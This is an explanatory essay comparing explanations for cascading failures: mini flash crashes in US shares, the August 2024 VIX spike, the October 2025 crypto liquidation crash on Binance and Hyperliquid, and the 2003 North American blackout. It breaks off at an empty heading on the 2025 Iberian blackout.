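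Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, attributed mini flash crashes to crowds of trading algorithms. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, attributed them to a gap in a trading rule. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single large order was often enough to cause one.

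| Study | Sample | Events | Precision of time stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | US shares, 2006 to 2011 | 18,520 | Milliseconds |
| Golub and colleagues | US shares, September to November 2008 and May 2010 | 5,140 | 25 milliseconds |
| Braun and colleagues | S&P 500 companies, 2007 and 2008 | 5,529 | One second |

Cheap shares meet the definition more easily. Prices usually move in steps of at least a cent, so ten steps down in a row add up to more than 0.8% of the price of any share that costs less than $12.50. One example in Johnson's paper is a share worth about $1.57 that lost 22 cents in 25 milliseconds. Financial companies had by far the most events, and the definition may partly explain this, since many of their shares became cheap in the 2008 crisis.

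### Crowds of algorithms

Johnson and colleagues found about ten times as many events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as events lasting 900 to 1,000. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, in which larger events are steadily rarer, as ordinary price moves do. The pattern broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realize that she is in checkmate, and the researchers concluded that on shorter timescales people drop out and only machines trade.

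They explained the change with a model. *N* agents watch the last *m* price moves and note only whether each was up or down. A strategy is a rule that gives a decision for every possible history. Each agent has a few strategies, uses whichever has done best recently, and stays out of the market if none has done well. There are effectively 2^(*m*+1) different strategies, and the behavior of the market depends on the ratio

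η = 2^(*m*+1) / *N*

When η is above 1, there are more strategies than agents, so few agents share one. When it is below 1, many agents use the same strategy and unintentionally buy or sell together. Very fast algorithms have to be simple and can't use much past information, so Johnson and colleagues expected *m* to be small and crowding to be common.

Suppose there are 1,000 agents. If they look at the last 12 moves, there are 8,192 strategies, and the paper's formula gives a typical price fluctuation of about 30 units, roughly what 1,000 people would produce by tossing coins. If they look at only the last three moves, there are 16 strategies, with about 60 agents per strategy, and the typical fluctuation is between 144 and 204 units.

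This would be emergent interaction, because the agents share a signal, the price, that their own trades move. A fall can also lead to more selling. Once the last three moves have all been down, another fall leaves that history unchanged, so the same crowd sells again until its strategy loses its advantage. The model can produce a rebound in a similar way, without any news.

The model broadly matches the data, but Johnson and colleagues never observed a crowd, because they had price data but no information about who was trading. The speed of the events doesn't establish that there was a crowd either. Nobody can react to a fall that takes 25 milliseconds, but a single order, possibly sent by a person, can use up ten price levels in that time. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that choosing between explanations might require the identity of trades and details of how each exchange worked.

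They did argue that the events were not simply the product of a faulty rule "for crashes", such as the uptick rule, which restricts bets on a falling share price. Crashes and spikes were about equally common, and a rule that affects only falling prices should not produce as many spikes as crashes. This is a good argument, but it does not exclude rules that apply in both directions.

*Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), the University of Miami's press release for the journal version published that year, went much further, reporting that the team had ruled out regulations and mistaken trades as causes. The passages of the journal version quoted in Laly and Petitjean's review, *Mini Flash Crashes* (2019), do not go that far. They still refer only to rules meant to control price moves in one direction. They also describe the events as typically more than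 30 standard deviations larger than the price moves around them, and so unlikely to be chance. The size of the events does not rule out an oversized order as the cause.

### How a sweep order empties one exchange

Golub and colleagues presented their result as the opposite of Johnson's, although the rule they blamed applies equally to rising and falling prices. At the time, US shares traded on many exchanges at once, 13 of them public. Under the *order protection rule*, which took effect in summer 2007, an exchange could not fill an order at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. It had to send the order to the exchange with the better price.

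That takes time, so the SEC allowed an exception. A trader can mark an order as an *intermarket sweep order*, and the exchange that receives it fills it immediately without checking other exchanges. The trader must simultaneously send orders to every exchange showing a better price, for as many shares as each displays at its best price. The trader does not have to wait to see the next-best prices.

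Suppose buyers on two exchanges are offering the following (the numbers are invented):

| Price | Buyers on exchange A | Buyers on exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 100 shares | 100 shares |
| $19.99 | None | 2,000 shares |
| $19.95, and every five cents down to $19.50 | 100 shares at each price | None |

1. A trader in a hurry sends a sweep order to sell 1,100 shares on A, for no less than $19.50 each, and another to sell 100 shares on B.
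2. B's buyer takes 100 shares at $20.00. The trader has now complied with the rule, because $20.00 was B's best price.
3. On A, 100 shares sell at $20.00, 100 at $19.95, and so on down to $19.50.
4. The buyers of 2,000 shares at $19.99 on B get nothing, because the rule did not protect their offer.

The price on A has fallen ten times in a row within a few milliseconds, for a total drop of 2.5%. This meets Nanex's definition of a mini flash crash, although no agent reacted to another. The trader received an average of $19.75 on A, while buyers on B would have paid $19.99 for every share. If the next trade happens on B, a combined record of both exchanges will show the price jumping back up.

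Ordinary orders can have a similar effect through automatic routing. If A isn't showing the best price, it sends B enough of an incoming order to use up B's best offer and fills the rest itself at whatever prices it has. Laly and Petitjean note that with ordinary orders the exchange has to wait for the others to update their quotes first, which makes the effect less severe.

### What the sweep markings prove

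US trade records mark sweep orders. Golub and colleagues used this mark to classify 3,488 of their events (67.85%) as initiated by sweep orders and 238 (4.64%) as initiated by automatic routing. They could not classify the other 1,414 (27.51%). They had chosen the four months with the most events, and more than half of the events came from October 2008. But sweep orders also initiated about 67% of the events in May 2010, so the result does not depend on the worst weeks of the financial crisis.

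"Initiated" is a misleading word for this category. An event qualified if all its trades carried the sweep mark, except perhaps a few at the start that took place at normal prices. The trades would carry the same marks whether one trader sent a single huge order, as in the example above, or ten algorithms sent sweep orders in response to each other's trades. The classification therefore identifies the type of order but can't separate an infrastructure artifact from an emergent interaction.

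Golub and colleagues also did not compare the events with ordinary trading, where sweep orders are common. On average, 87% of the trades in an event carried the sweep mark. Virgilio and Parco Espinoza (2023), in *The impact of Intermarket Sweep Orders on volatility*, cite a study of 120 shares in 2007 and 2008 in which sweep orders made up 46% of all trades. If each event came from one order and the type of order made no difference, one would expect about 46% of events to be sweep events. The actual figure was 68%, so sweep orders were overrepresented, but by much less than one might infer from the 87%.

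Even this difference may instead arise because traders hurry when prices are moving, and use sweep orders when they are in a hurry. In another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, McInish, Upson and Wood (2014) compared the use of sweep orders before, on and after May 6, 2010, and found it was much heavier on the day itself. In the shares that fell most, sweep orders accounted for more than 65% of the selling on the way down and about 53% of the buying on the way back up. They believed the orders had contributed to both moves, but the same figures would result if traders had switched to faster orders under stress.

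The claim that the rule was at fault depends on other exchanges having had better prices. Golub and colleagues write that this was true in many cases but don't say how many. If other exchanges had no better prices, a stricter rule would not have prevented the fall.

Their data also contain some evidence of agents' reactions. In 38% of the events, the best displayed offer disappeared without a trade because someone had canceled it before the public feed could show the change. The data don't include the reasons for these cancellations, but a trader may well cancel an offer after seeing a trade on another exchange.

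Virgilio and Parco Espinoza instead simulated two exchanges, varying the share of sweep orders from 0 to 90%. In quiet markets, sweep orders made prices less stable. When fast traders made up half of the activity, the gap between the highest and lowest price rose from 0.035 without sweep orders to 0.060 at a 90% share. In stressed markets, which had more orders to trade immediately, the gap was already 1.044 without sweep orders, and adding them mostly made no significant difference.

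Virgilio and Parco Espinoza suggest that the second result, if further research confirms it, would rule out a role for sweep orders in the 2010 crash and in smaller ones. That doesn't follow for mini flash crashes. They measured the gap over a whole run of 10,000 steps, which is weak evidence about a price that drops and recovers within a second. Their other measure, the share of trades that changed the price, is more relevant, and it rose with sweep orders in stressed markets too. The simulated traders also choose order types at random, so the model could not have produced Johnson's crowds.

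Real markets offer better tests of whether the rule was necessary. Johnson and colleagues' data began in January 2006, about a year and a half before the rule took effect, so researchers could have treated its introduction as a natural experiment. None of the three teams compared the number of events before and after, and the financial crisis began at about the same time, which would have made any change hard to interpret.

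Mini flash crashes also occur in Europe, where the US rule doesn't apply. *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Félez-Viñas, who counted 2,105 in Spain and 947 in Italy within about six months. She found that spreading trading over several exchanges reduced the number of crashes and sped up recovery. Mini flash crashes therefore don't require the US rule, though many of the American ones might not have happened without it.

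Golub and Johnson disagreed more about the mechanism than about who caused the crashes. Only brokers and traders with special access can send sweep orders. Because the crashes happened so fast, Golub and colleagues thought high-frequency traders had probably sent the orders, but they said this was speculation.

### Single large orders

Braun and colleagues asked whether mini flash crashes needed feedback between algorithms. For each event, they looked for the largest jump in the best quote, which is the best offer to buy in a crash or the best offer to sell in a spike. Many small jumps would suggest a series of small orders that only machines could send so quickly, while one big jump would suggest a single large order that a person or a machine could have sent.

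They found a jump of at least 0.5% in 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes. In 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes, the largest jump alone exceeded the 0.8% threshold. They concluded that feedback between high-frequency traders did not necessarily cause most events.

This result is weaker than it may appear, because the average crash in the data was about 1.4%. A jump of 0.5% would explain only about a third of that, and the rest could come from other traders' reactions. In the terms of the 2010 dispute, the large order could have triggered the crash and the algorithms could have amplified it. The quote can also jump without a large order if buyers cancel their bids.

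The time stamps make it harder to tell whether a burst of trades came from one order or from several algorithms reacting to each other. Braun and colleagues knew the order of trades within each second but not their exact times, so they spaced them evenly and widened the time window in the definition of a mini flash crash from 1.5 to two seconds. The fastest traders could respond to a new quote in two or three milliseconds, so more than 300 successive reactions could fit into one second. Both kinds of burst can therefore have identical time stamps. The team recommended repeating the analysis with millisecond data.

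Some of their own results are also hard to explain by one order in one share. Nearly a fifth of the events happened in the same second as at least one other. At 10:35:01 on December 10, 2008, there were eight, all crashes, in the shares of six energy companies on four exchanges. One trader may have been selling a whole group of shares, or several algorithms may have followed the same signal. Some overlap is also to be expected because so many of the events fell in a few weeks of 2008.

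Braun and colleagues judged the size of an order by how far it moved the quote, so "large" is relative here. Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008 and Apple had nine. Goldman's order book had many empty price levels, while Apple's was densely filled, so the same order would have moved Goldman's price much further.

They had shown only that people could have caused many of the events. Laly and Petitjean nevertheless summarize the result as suggesting that human traders had caused most of them. This jump is similar to the one in the Miami press release, but in the opposite direction.

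### Finer data and thinner books

In *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, members of the same research group, repeated the study with better data. They examined 100 heavily traded shares in each of two years, with time stamps in milliseconds for 2014 and nanoseconds for 2021. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Much of the increase came from January 28, 2021, when American Airlines alone had 444 events during a short squeeze, a rush to buy by traders who had bet on falling prices.

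Large jumps in the quote were again common, but they tended to coincide with small trading volumes. The difference between the best offers to buy and sell also widened before the events began. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a temporary shortage of offers. When traders cancel their offers, gaps open in the order book, and then even a modest order moves the price a long way. The researchers also noticed that the largest jumps came after an event had started, which is evidence against the earlier idea that a large order triggers the event.

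Golub and colleagues had seen no such warning. The gap was stable for the 60 seconds before an event and widened only afterwards. The two results may be compatible because the teams measured time differently. Henrichs's team counted 400 changes in the gap before each event, which can happen very quickly in a busy share, while Golub's team averaged prices over tenths of a second. A shortage that began a few milliseconds before the fall would be visible only in the finer data.

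Most of the events came shortly after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. or after it closed at 4 p.m. The events after the close are a problem for Golub's explanation. The order protection rule applies only between those hours, so a gap in the rule can't have caused them. The lack of any protection after the close might have caused them, but then sweep orders would be irrelevant.

Henrichs and colleagues describe the events as driven by a lack of offers rather than by reactions, and argue that it doesn't matter whether people or algorithms canceled the offers. But the reason for canceling matters for attribution. The shortage was itself an emergent interaction if traders withdrew because they had seen others withdraw, as may have happened in May 2010, but not if each followed a routine, such as closing positions at the end of the day. The data can't distinguish these cases because they include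 only the best quotes and the trades, not the full order book or the traders' identities.

### Who was trading

A few researchers have had data identifying the type of trader. One Nasdaq dataset shows whether each side of a trade was one of 26 high-frequency firms. Brogaard and co-authors used it to study extreme price moves over ten-second intervals. According to Laly and Petitjean, Brogaard's team found that high-frequency traders usually absorbed the buying or selling pressure when a single share moved, but not when several moved at once.

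Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, reached a different answer by defining the events differently. They followed each run of price moves from beginning to end instead of using fixed ten-second windows, which can include part of the recovery and so can make buying after a crash look like buying during it. They found no evidence that high-frequency traders triggered the events, but found that these traders added to the pressure in the direction the price was already moving.

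This is the most direct evidence that traders made the events worse, and it is more consistent with traders amplifying the events than triggering them. But as Desagre and colleagues explained in their 2019 draft, the dataset leaves out high-frequency trading by large, diversified firms. It also covers only trades on Nasdaq, about 36% of the total in the shares they studied, so a firm that was selling there could have been buying elsewhere.

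Studies of slower events point in a similar direction. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, found that high-frequency traders used up offers to trade when those offers were most needed, while slower traders supplied them. A research note from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, found that "hybrid" firms appeared to drive the price moves. These firms mainly trade for clients but may use technology similar to that of high-frequency traders.

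The proposed remedies still depend on the diagnosis. Johnson and colleagues suggested adding agents whose strategies run against the popular ones, which in their model could shrink the events to about a tenth of their size. Golub and colleagues asked regulators to consider banning sweep orders. They also considered extending protection to every price in the order book, but thought it would be costly and complex, since offers could vanish before an order reached them. Banning sweep orders might prevent many of the events in which one order runs through a single exchange's book, but it would not prevent events after 4 p.m., and traders might still cancel their offers just before the next order arrived.

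## Computed prices in the market shocks of August 2024 and October 2025

The disputes over US share crashes were mostly about who had traded and under which rules. In two later shocks, suspicion fell on formulas that combine many quotes or trades into one number. In the shock of August 5, 2024, that number was the VIX, an index of how sharply investors expect US shares to move. In the shock of October 10, 2025, it was the value that Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, put on its customers' collateral. A misleading VIX can alarm people, but an exchange's software starts selling when it computes too low a value for collateral.

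### The VIX before the opening bell

*The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (2024) describes how weak US data set off a rush to close trades made with borrowed money in early August 2024. Japanese shares fell 12% on August 5. Before the US share market opened that morning, the VIX rose 180% to 65.7, its largest one-day jump ever and a level it had previously reached only in the crises of 2008 and March 2020. It closed at 38.57, according to *Pre-market trades blamed for record Vix surge*.

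Todorov and Vilkov (2024), in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, traced much of the jump to the formula. It uses options on the S&P 500 that expire in about a month. Many are put options, which pay out if the S&P 500 falls below a set level, the strike, and so work as insurance against a crash. For each option, the calculation takes the midpoint between the best quotes to buy and to sell, whether or not anyone trades. Apart from a small correction,

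VIX² ∝ sum over all options of (gap between strikes × midpoint ÷ strike²)

Dividing by the square of the strike gives extra weight to puts that insure against deep crashes. Per dollar of price, a put with a strike 20% below the current S&P 500 counts about 1.56 times as much as one with a strike at the current level.

These puts are cheap and few people trade them. In Todorov and Vilkov's example, market makers bid 5 cents and ask 15, so the midpoint is 10. If both quotes rise by 5 cents, the midpoint rises to 15. But if market makers expect many buyers and no sellers, they may bid 10 and ask 30, which doubles the midpoint to 20 even if no one trades.

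The data for August 5 fit this account. On some puts that pay off only in a deep crash, the gap between the bid and ask exceeded 80% of the midpoint, compared with about 25% on other days. Puts with strikes below the current S&P 500 accounted for about 86% of the jump, but trading in them was not much heavier than on other mornings.

VIX futures, which are bets on the index's later level, rose far less than the index, and the gap between the index and the nearest contract reached a record. Futures should move less than the index in a panic, because traders expect some of the panic to pass before the contract expires, but that was also true in 2008 and 2020, when the gap was smaller. Options with strikes near the S&P 500's level at the time also implied a much smaller rise in expected volatility.

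Wider spreads can't explain the whole jump, though. If the quotes to buy had stayed the same while every spread widened from 25% to 80% of the midpoint, the midpoints would have risen by about 46%. The VIX would have risen by only about 21%, because it varies with the square root of option prices. Market makers must therefore have raised their quotes to buy a great deal too, and they were willing to trade at those prices, if only for a few contracts.

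This gives some support to Cboe, which owns the index. Cboe acknowledged that thin trading had played a role but said investors' anxiety justified the surge, as Bloomberg's *Wall Street's fear gauge spike isn't that surprising in panicked market* (2024) reports. It later defended its method against the BIS study, according to Global Trading's *CBOE hits back at BIS VIX criticisms*. Most likely, a real rise in fear caused part of the VIX's rise, and the peak was largely an artifact of the calculation. The index still closed about 15 points above its level before the jump.

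### How forced selling feeds on itself

The crypto crash centered on *perpetual futures*, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. Traders put up collateral worth a fraction of their position. Someone with $10,000 of collateral can bet $100,000 on bitcoin rising, and a 10% fall then wipes out the collateral. Before that happens, say after a 9% fall, the exchange's software closes the position by selling, which is called a *liquidation*.

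At 4:50 p.m. in Washington (20:50 UTC), President Trump posted that he would put an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than $10,000 within minutes, according to Molly White's newsletter.

Suppose each dollar of forced selling lowers the price enough to force another *k* dollars of selling. The total is then

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

Forced selling doubles the first wave when *k* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or above, the selling continues until new buyers arrive or the leveraged positions run out. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the process as "subcritical", meaning *k* is below 1. Its detailed liquidation records begin in May 2025, so October 10 is the only historical crash it could measure.

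A thinner order book makes *k* larger. Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds* adds up offers to buy bitcoin perpetual futures within half a percent of the current price. These offers came to $53.57 million that afternoon, averaged $18.73 million during the worst 40 minutes and fell to $170,000 at 21:27.

Nobody knows exactly how much the exchanges liquidated. CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash* gives the usual figure of about $19.3 billion from nearly 1.7 million traders, citing the data service CoinGlass. Amberdata counted $9.89 billion on nine exchanges. A Financial Stability Institute paper, summarized in a Proof of Talk blog post, treats $19 billion as a lower bound because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second.

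The same limits distort comparisons between exchanges. CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade* reports more than $10 billion in liquidations on Hyperliquid and roughly $2.4 billion on Binance. Hyperliquid runs on a public blockchain, so anyone can read its records, and an exchange that reports only some of its liquidations will look less affected by comparison.

### When the losers cannot pay

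When one trader wins a dollar on a perpetual future, another loses a dollar. If bitcoin falls 15% before the exchange can sell the position above, the trader has lost $15,000 but put up only $10,000. The exchange takes the missing $5,000 from an insurance fund. If the fund cannot cover the losses, the exchange uses *auto-deleveraging*: it closes winning traders' positions early so that it does not owe them further gains.

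According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), this affected about $2.05 billion of positions on Hyperliquid that day, many of them within the five minutes after 21:16. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) puts the exchange's shortfall at $304.5 million and the amount it took from traders with winning positions at $704.6 million, 2.3 times as much.

Many of the winners were market makers, who hold coins and offset the risk with an equal bet on a falling price. Auto-deleveraging closed even profitable positions like these (cryptonewz, 2026). A market maker whose bet is closed still has the coins, and has good reason to sell them or stop offering to buy more, which would deepen the fall. But auto-deleveraging can also slow a fall, because the exchange settles a loser's position against a winner's instead of selling it into an empty order book.

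### What the collateral was worth

Binance accepted several tokens as collateral, including USDe, WBETH and BNSOL. USDe is meant to be worth one dollar. *Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, explains that USDe's issuer, Ethena, typically holds ether and an equal bet against ether in perpetual futures, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. WBETH and BNSOL represent holdings of ether and SOL that earn rewards.

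Binance valued USDe, WBETH and BNSOL largely from its own order books. That evening USDe fell to $0.65 there. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* gives a low of $430.65 for WBETH, when ether was at $3,435, and $34.90 for BNSOL, when SOL was at $168.79. The latter two tokens were thus selling roughly 87% and 79% below the coins they represented.

Suppose a trader has 100,000 USDe as collateral and a $20,000 loss on futures, and must keep $50,000 in the account. With USDe at $1, the account is worth $80,000, which is above the minimum. With USDe at $0.65, it is worth $45,000 and Binance liquidates it, although futures prices have not changed and USDe still trades near a dollar elsewhere. If Binance then sells the USDe into the same order book, the price drops further and another account falls below its minimum.

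Days before the crash, Binance had announced that it would start valuing WBETH and BNSOL by the assets they represented. It had not finished the change when the crash came, according to Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*.

### Leverage or Binance

Binance blamed the tariff news and traders' leverage. As evidence, it said in its October 12 statement, reproduced in Deep News' *Binance* (2025), that the market hit bottom between 21:20 and 21:21, while the collateral tokens did not fall severely until after 21:36. According to cryptonewz's *Binance pins crypto's worst-ever liquidation day on macro risks, not exchange failure* (2026), Binance said in a longer report in January 2026 that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before the token prices went wrong.

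In the January report, Binance also admitted two faults. A database slowdown had delayed transfers between customers' accounts, and some customers saw balances of zero. The index that valued the three tokens had given too much weight to Binance's own order books, according to MEXC's *Binance Reveals Truth Behind October 10 Crypto Flash Crash* (2026). AMBCrypto reports that Binance accepted that the index contributed to some liquidations, but not that it caused the crash. Binance paid about $283 million to customers who had used the tokens as collateral, and more than $328 million in compensation overall. It also set up a $300 million goodwill program and a $100 million loan fund.

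Star Xu, who founded the rival exchange OKX, blamed the severity of the crash on traders who had borrowed against USDe in repeated loops and on treating USDe like cash, according to cryptonewz's *Founder of OKX … blames bitcoin’s October crash on Binance* (2026). Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly objected that USDe fell only after bitcoin had bottomed, and only on Binance, according to Bitcoinist's *OKX CEO Criticizes Binance Over October 10 Market Crash*. In October, Qureshi had blamed the fall in USDe on Binance's "poorly implemented" pricing, according to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*. That is compatible with his objection to Xu, because Binance could be responsible for the price of USDe without being responsible for the price of bitcoin.

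Others suspected direct human action. One account on Hyperliquid finished building a bet of about $400 million against bitcoin a minute before Trump's post. The timing suggests inside knowledge, but Galaxy argues that a bet of that size could not have caused the market-wide fall.

The times below come from Binance's accounts, Amberdata, Galaxy and *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
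|---|---|
| 20:50 | Trump's post; the wave of liquidations begins |
| 21:15 | Busiest minute, with $3.21 billion of liquidations |
| 21:16 to 21:21 | Hyperliquid closes many winning positions |
| 21:18 to 21:51 | Transfers between accounts on Binance are slow |
| 21:20 to 21:21 | Prices reach their low, by Binance's account |
| 21:20 to 21:42 | USDe starts to slip on Binance |
| 21:36 to 22:15 | Binance's index for the three tokens is off |
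| 21:42 to 21:51 | USDe reaches about $0.65 |

Amberdata's figures support Binance's main point. About 79% of the liquidations it counted had happened by 21:30, and the busiest minute came before either of Binance's faults. The pricing of USDe could therefore have caused at most the last fifth or quarter of liquidations, or nearly $5 billion if the total was $19 billion.

Amberdata's own account is less convincing. Amberdata dates the tariff announcement to 14:57 and attributes the market's collapse almost six hours later to a "collateral crash" at 20:50. But Galaxy dates the post about a 100% tariff to 20:50, and both Binance and Galaxy report that the collateral tokens began slipping at least half an hour after that.

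Binance's timeline does less to rule out the transfer fault as a cause, because that fault began two minutes before prices hit bottom. Customers who could not move money into their futures accounts could not save their positions. According to Proof of Talk, the Financial Stability Institute also reported that an outage had kept some investors from closing positions. Binance maintains that its core trading systems kept working. Settling this would require matching failed transfers to liquidated accounts, which only Binance could do.

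Liberty Street Economics offers another mechanism. When the yield on USDe fell, holders redeemed it, and Ethena had to sell ether and close its futures bets, which pushed ether's price down further. A commenter objected that Ethena had more than $9 billion in other stablecoins (tokens that hold a steady dollar value) and could pay redemptions without selling any ether. The post's charts cover 16 months and don't show what Ethena sold during the crucial hour. They do show USDe's total value shrinking by more than 13%, so the mechanism may have lowered ether's price afterwards, but there is little evidence that it deepened the crash.

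### Comparing prices across exchanges

The same asset trades on many exchanges, so an investigator can check whether a price moved everywhere or in one place. Bitcoin and ether fell across the market, and exchanges other than Binance carried out most of the recorded liquidations, which points to a market-wide cascade. USDe, by contrast, barely moved on Curve, an exchange that runs on a blockchain. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* quotes Ethena's founder as saying that Ethena redeemed $2 billion of USDe in 24 hours without trouble. If holders had lost faith in the token, it should have fallen on Curve too, so the $0.65 price on Binance was a local problem.

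Comparing prices across exchanges is cleaner than comparing the VIX with its futures, which measure slightly different things, but the exchanges still affect one another. A trader who loses collateral on Binance may sell coins on another exchange to raise cash, and a market maker with losses on Binance may withdraw its offers everywhere. A fault on Binance can therefore lower prices across the market. The order of events rules this out as a cause of the fall before 21:20, but not of the later selling.

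The comparison also shows where a price went wrong but not why. Slow transfers on Binance and congestion on the Ethereum blockchain hampered arbitrage that evening, so blocked traders may have contributed as much as a thin order book to the gap between Binance and other exchanges. The $0.65 price for USDe came from real sales, and the infrastructure artifact was Binance's decision to value everyone's collateral at that price.

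Other strange prices on Binance had simpler causes. The token IOTX appeared to trade at zero because of a display error, which arose when Binance changed the number of decimal places shortly beforehand. The token ATOM actually traded at extremely low prices because sellers were matched with forgotten offers to buy, some of which may have dated from 2019.

To find out how many liquidations the index caused, outsiders would have to replay each account with USDe valued at a dollar, and they lack the data. Binance no longer publishes files of individual liquidations, so *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), which compares seven crypto crashes, infers forced selling from its effects. According to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026), researchers can reconstruct Hyperliquid's auto-deleveraging in detail but cannot fully audit Binance's. The $283 million in compensation can't replace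 this data, because Binance based it on how far prices had recovered by midnight, not on the size of the positions it had closed.

Binance has since added the tokens' redemption value to its index, set a minimum price for USDe, and tightened the limits on how far the index can deviate. Galaxy, which discloses financial interests in both Binance and Hyperliquid, doubts that this makes the system safer. An exchange that prices a token by what its issuer promises to pay won't mark it down during a brief panic, but it will also keep lending against the token at full value if the issuer is really failing.

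## The blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2025 in Spain and Portugal

A power grid can collapse in much the same way as a leveraged market, with automatic disconnections in place of automatic sales. A *protection relay* measures the current and voltage on a line or at a power plant and disconnects, or trips, the line or plant when a reading crosses a set limit. This protects the equipment, but the rest of the grid has to take over its work, which changes the readings at other relays. Plant controllers adjust output to the conditions they measure, and operators in control rooms switch lines and tell plants to start or stop. These relays, controllers and operators are the agents here. Each follows its own settings or instructions, and most have data on only a small part of the grid.

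### Trees, alarms and relays in Ohio

The blackout of August 14, 2003, affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (April 2004) traced it to northern Ohio and the utility FirstEnergy.

Power lines heat up and sag when they carry more current. Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three of FirstEnergy's main lines sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. The lines were carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated load, so none should have failed. After each line failed, its power moved to the remaining lines, which sagged further.

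FirstEnergy's operators did not notice because their alarm software had stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m., without any warning on their screens. General Electric, which supplied the software, later traced the fault to a race condition that had put the alarm program into an endless loop. People at other organizations phoned to report problems, but the operators trusted their own screens, which showed no alarms. The regional coordinator had also lost its overview, because an analyst had turned off a monitoring tool's automatic runs to correct an error and forgotten to turn them back on.

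At 4:05:57 a relay disconnected another line, Sammis–Star. The line's high current and low voltage matched the relay's settings for a short circuit, although there was none. The Task Force concluded that nobody could have stopped the cascade after this point. Relays across the region disconnected lines and power plants as the surges reached them, and within about seven minutes more than 500 generating units had shut down.

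The investigators simulated the grid as it was at 3:05, just before the first tree contact, and found that it could have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 components. The heavy power flows that afternoon were therefore not enough to explain the collapse. The investigators also found that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped would have prevented the blackout. That is about 2% of the 61,800 MW that customers eventually lost.

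Until 4:06, the main causes were local: tall trees, a software bug and people who lacked information. After that, the failure grew through emergent interaction, as relays responded to disturbances that other relays had just made worse. The software bug, a race condition, is harder to classify because it disconnected nothing itself. It was a but-for cause only if operators with working alarms would have cut off customers in time, and simulating the grid cannot show whether they would have.

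The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups: inadequate understanding of the system, inadequate awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming and inadequate support from regional coordinators. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) also lists a local shortage of reactive power, which grids need to keep voltage up. These are mostly organizational failings, and they do more to explain why the cascade could start than why it spread so far.

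### Whether large blackouts need a special cause

By contrast, Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson, David Newman and colleagues saw large blackouts as a normal result of how grids develop. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics* (2020) describes a slow process and a fast one. In the slow process, which takes years, demand grows and companies use up spare capacity, because idle equipment costs money, until a blackout prompts them to strengthen whatever failed. The fast process takes minutes, as a fault spreads from one overloaded part to the next. The slow process keeps returning the grid to a *critical state*, in which a small fault may stay contained or black out half a continent.

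Researchers often compare this to a sandpile. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) explains that the pile steepens as grains fall on it, until one more grain can start an avalanche of any size. There is then little point in asking what was special about the last grain.

The main evidence is the distribution of blackout sizes. In 2004, Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole published an analysis of 15 years of North American blackouts. The larger ones roughly followed a power law, in which the chance that a blackout exceeds size *x* is

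P(size > *x*) ∝ *x*^(−α)

Suppose that blackout sizes follow a power law with α equal to 1, and that one blackout in 100 cuts off more than a million customers. One in 1,000 will then cut off more than ten million. If the chance fell exponentially with size instead, only one in 10²⁰ would. The team also found that blackouts were moderately correlated over long periods, and a simulated sandpile produced similar patterns.

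Other mechanisms can produce the same curve, however. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) points out that city sizes also follow a power law, and argues that blackout sizes follow one because of the sizes of the cities they hit. In US data, the values of α for cities and blackouts are very similar, and both are high enough for the average size to be finite. Some models of critical grids give an α of 0.5, at which the average would keep growing as more blackouts were recorded.

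Not every simulation produces a power law, either. In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) describe newer studies in which blackouts were either very small or very large, and try to reconcile these results with the power law by varying the model's assumptions, such as how much overload a line can tolerate. The size distribution is therefore fairly weak evidence that real grids are in a critical state.

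Even if the theory is right, it explains how often large blackouts occur but not why one occurred on August 14, 2003. It would have been equally consistent with a blackout in Texas the following spring.

Supporters can reply that investigating one blackout at a time misses the effect of companies using up their spare capacity. If they keep doing so, trimming trees in Ohio will change where the next large blackout starts but perhaps not how often large blackouts happen. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues found in simulations that measures against small blackouts could make large ones more frequent in the long run. This is a good argument about prevention, and it suggests why a utility might end up with so little margin. But it can't replace the Task Force's explanation, because operators couldn't use it to decide when to cut off 1,500 MW of load or which load to cut.

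### Rising voltage in Spain

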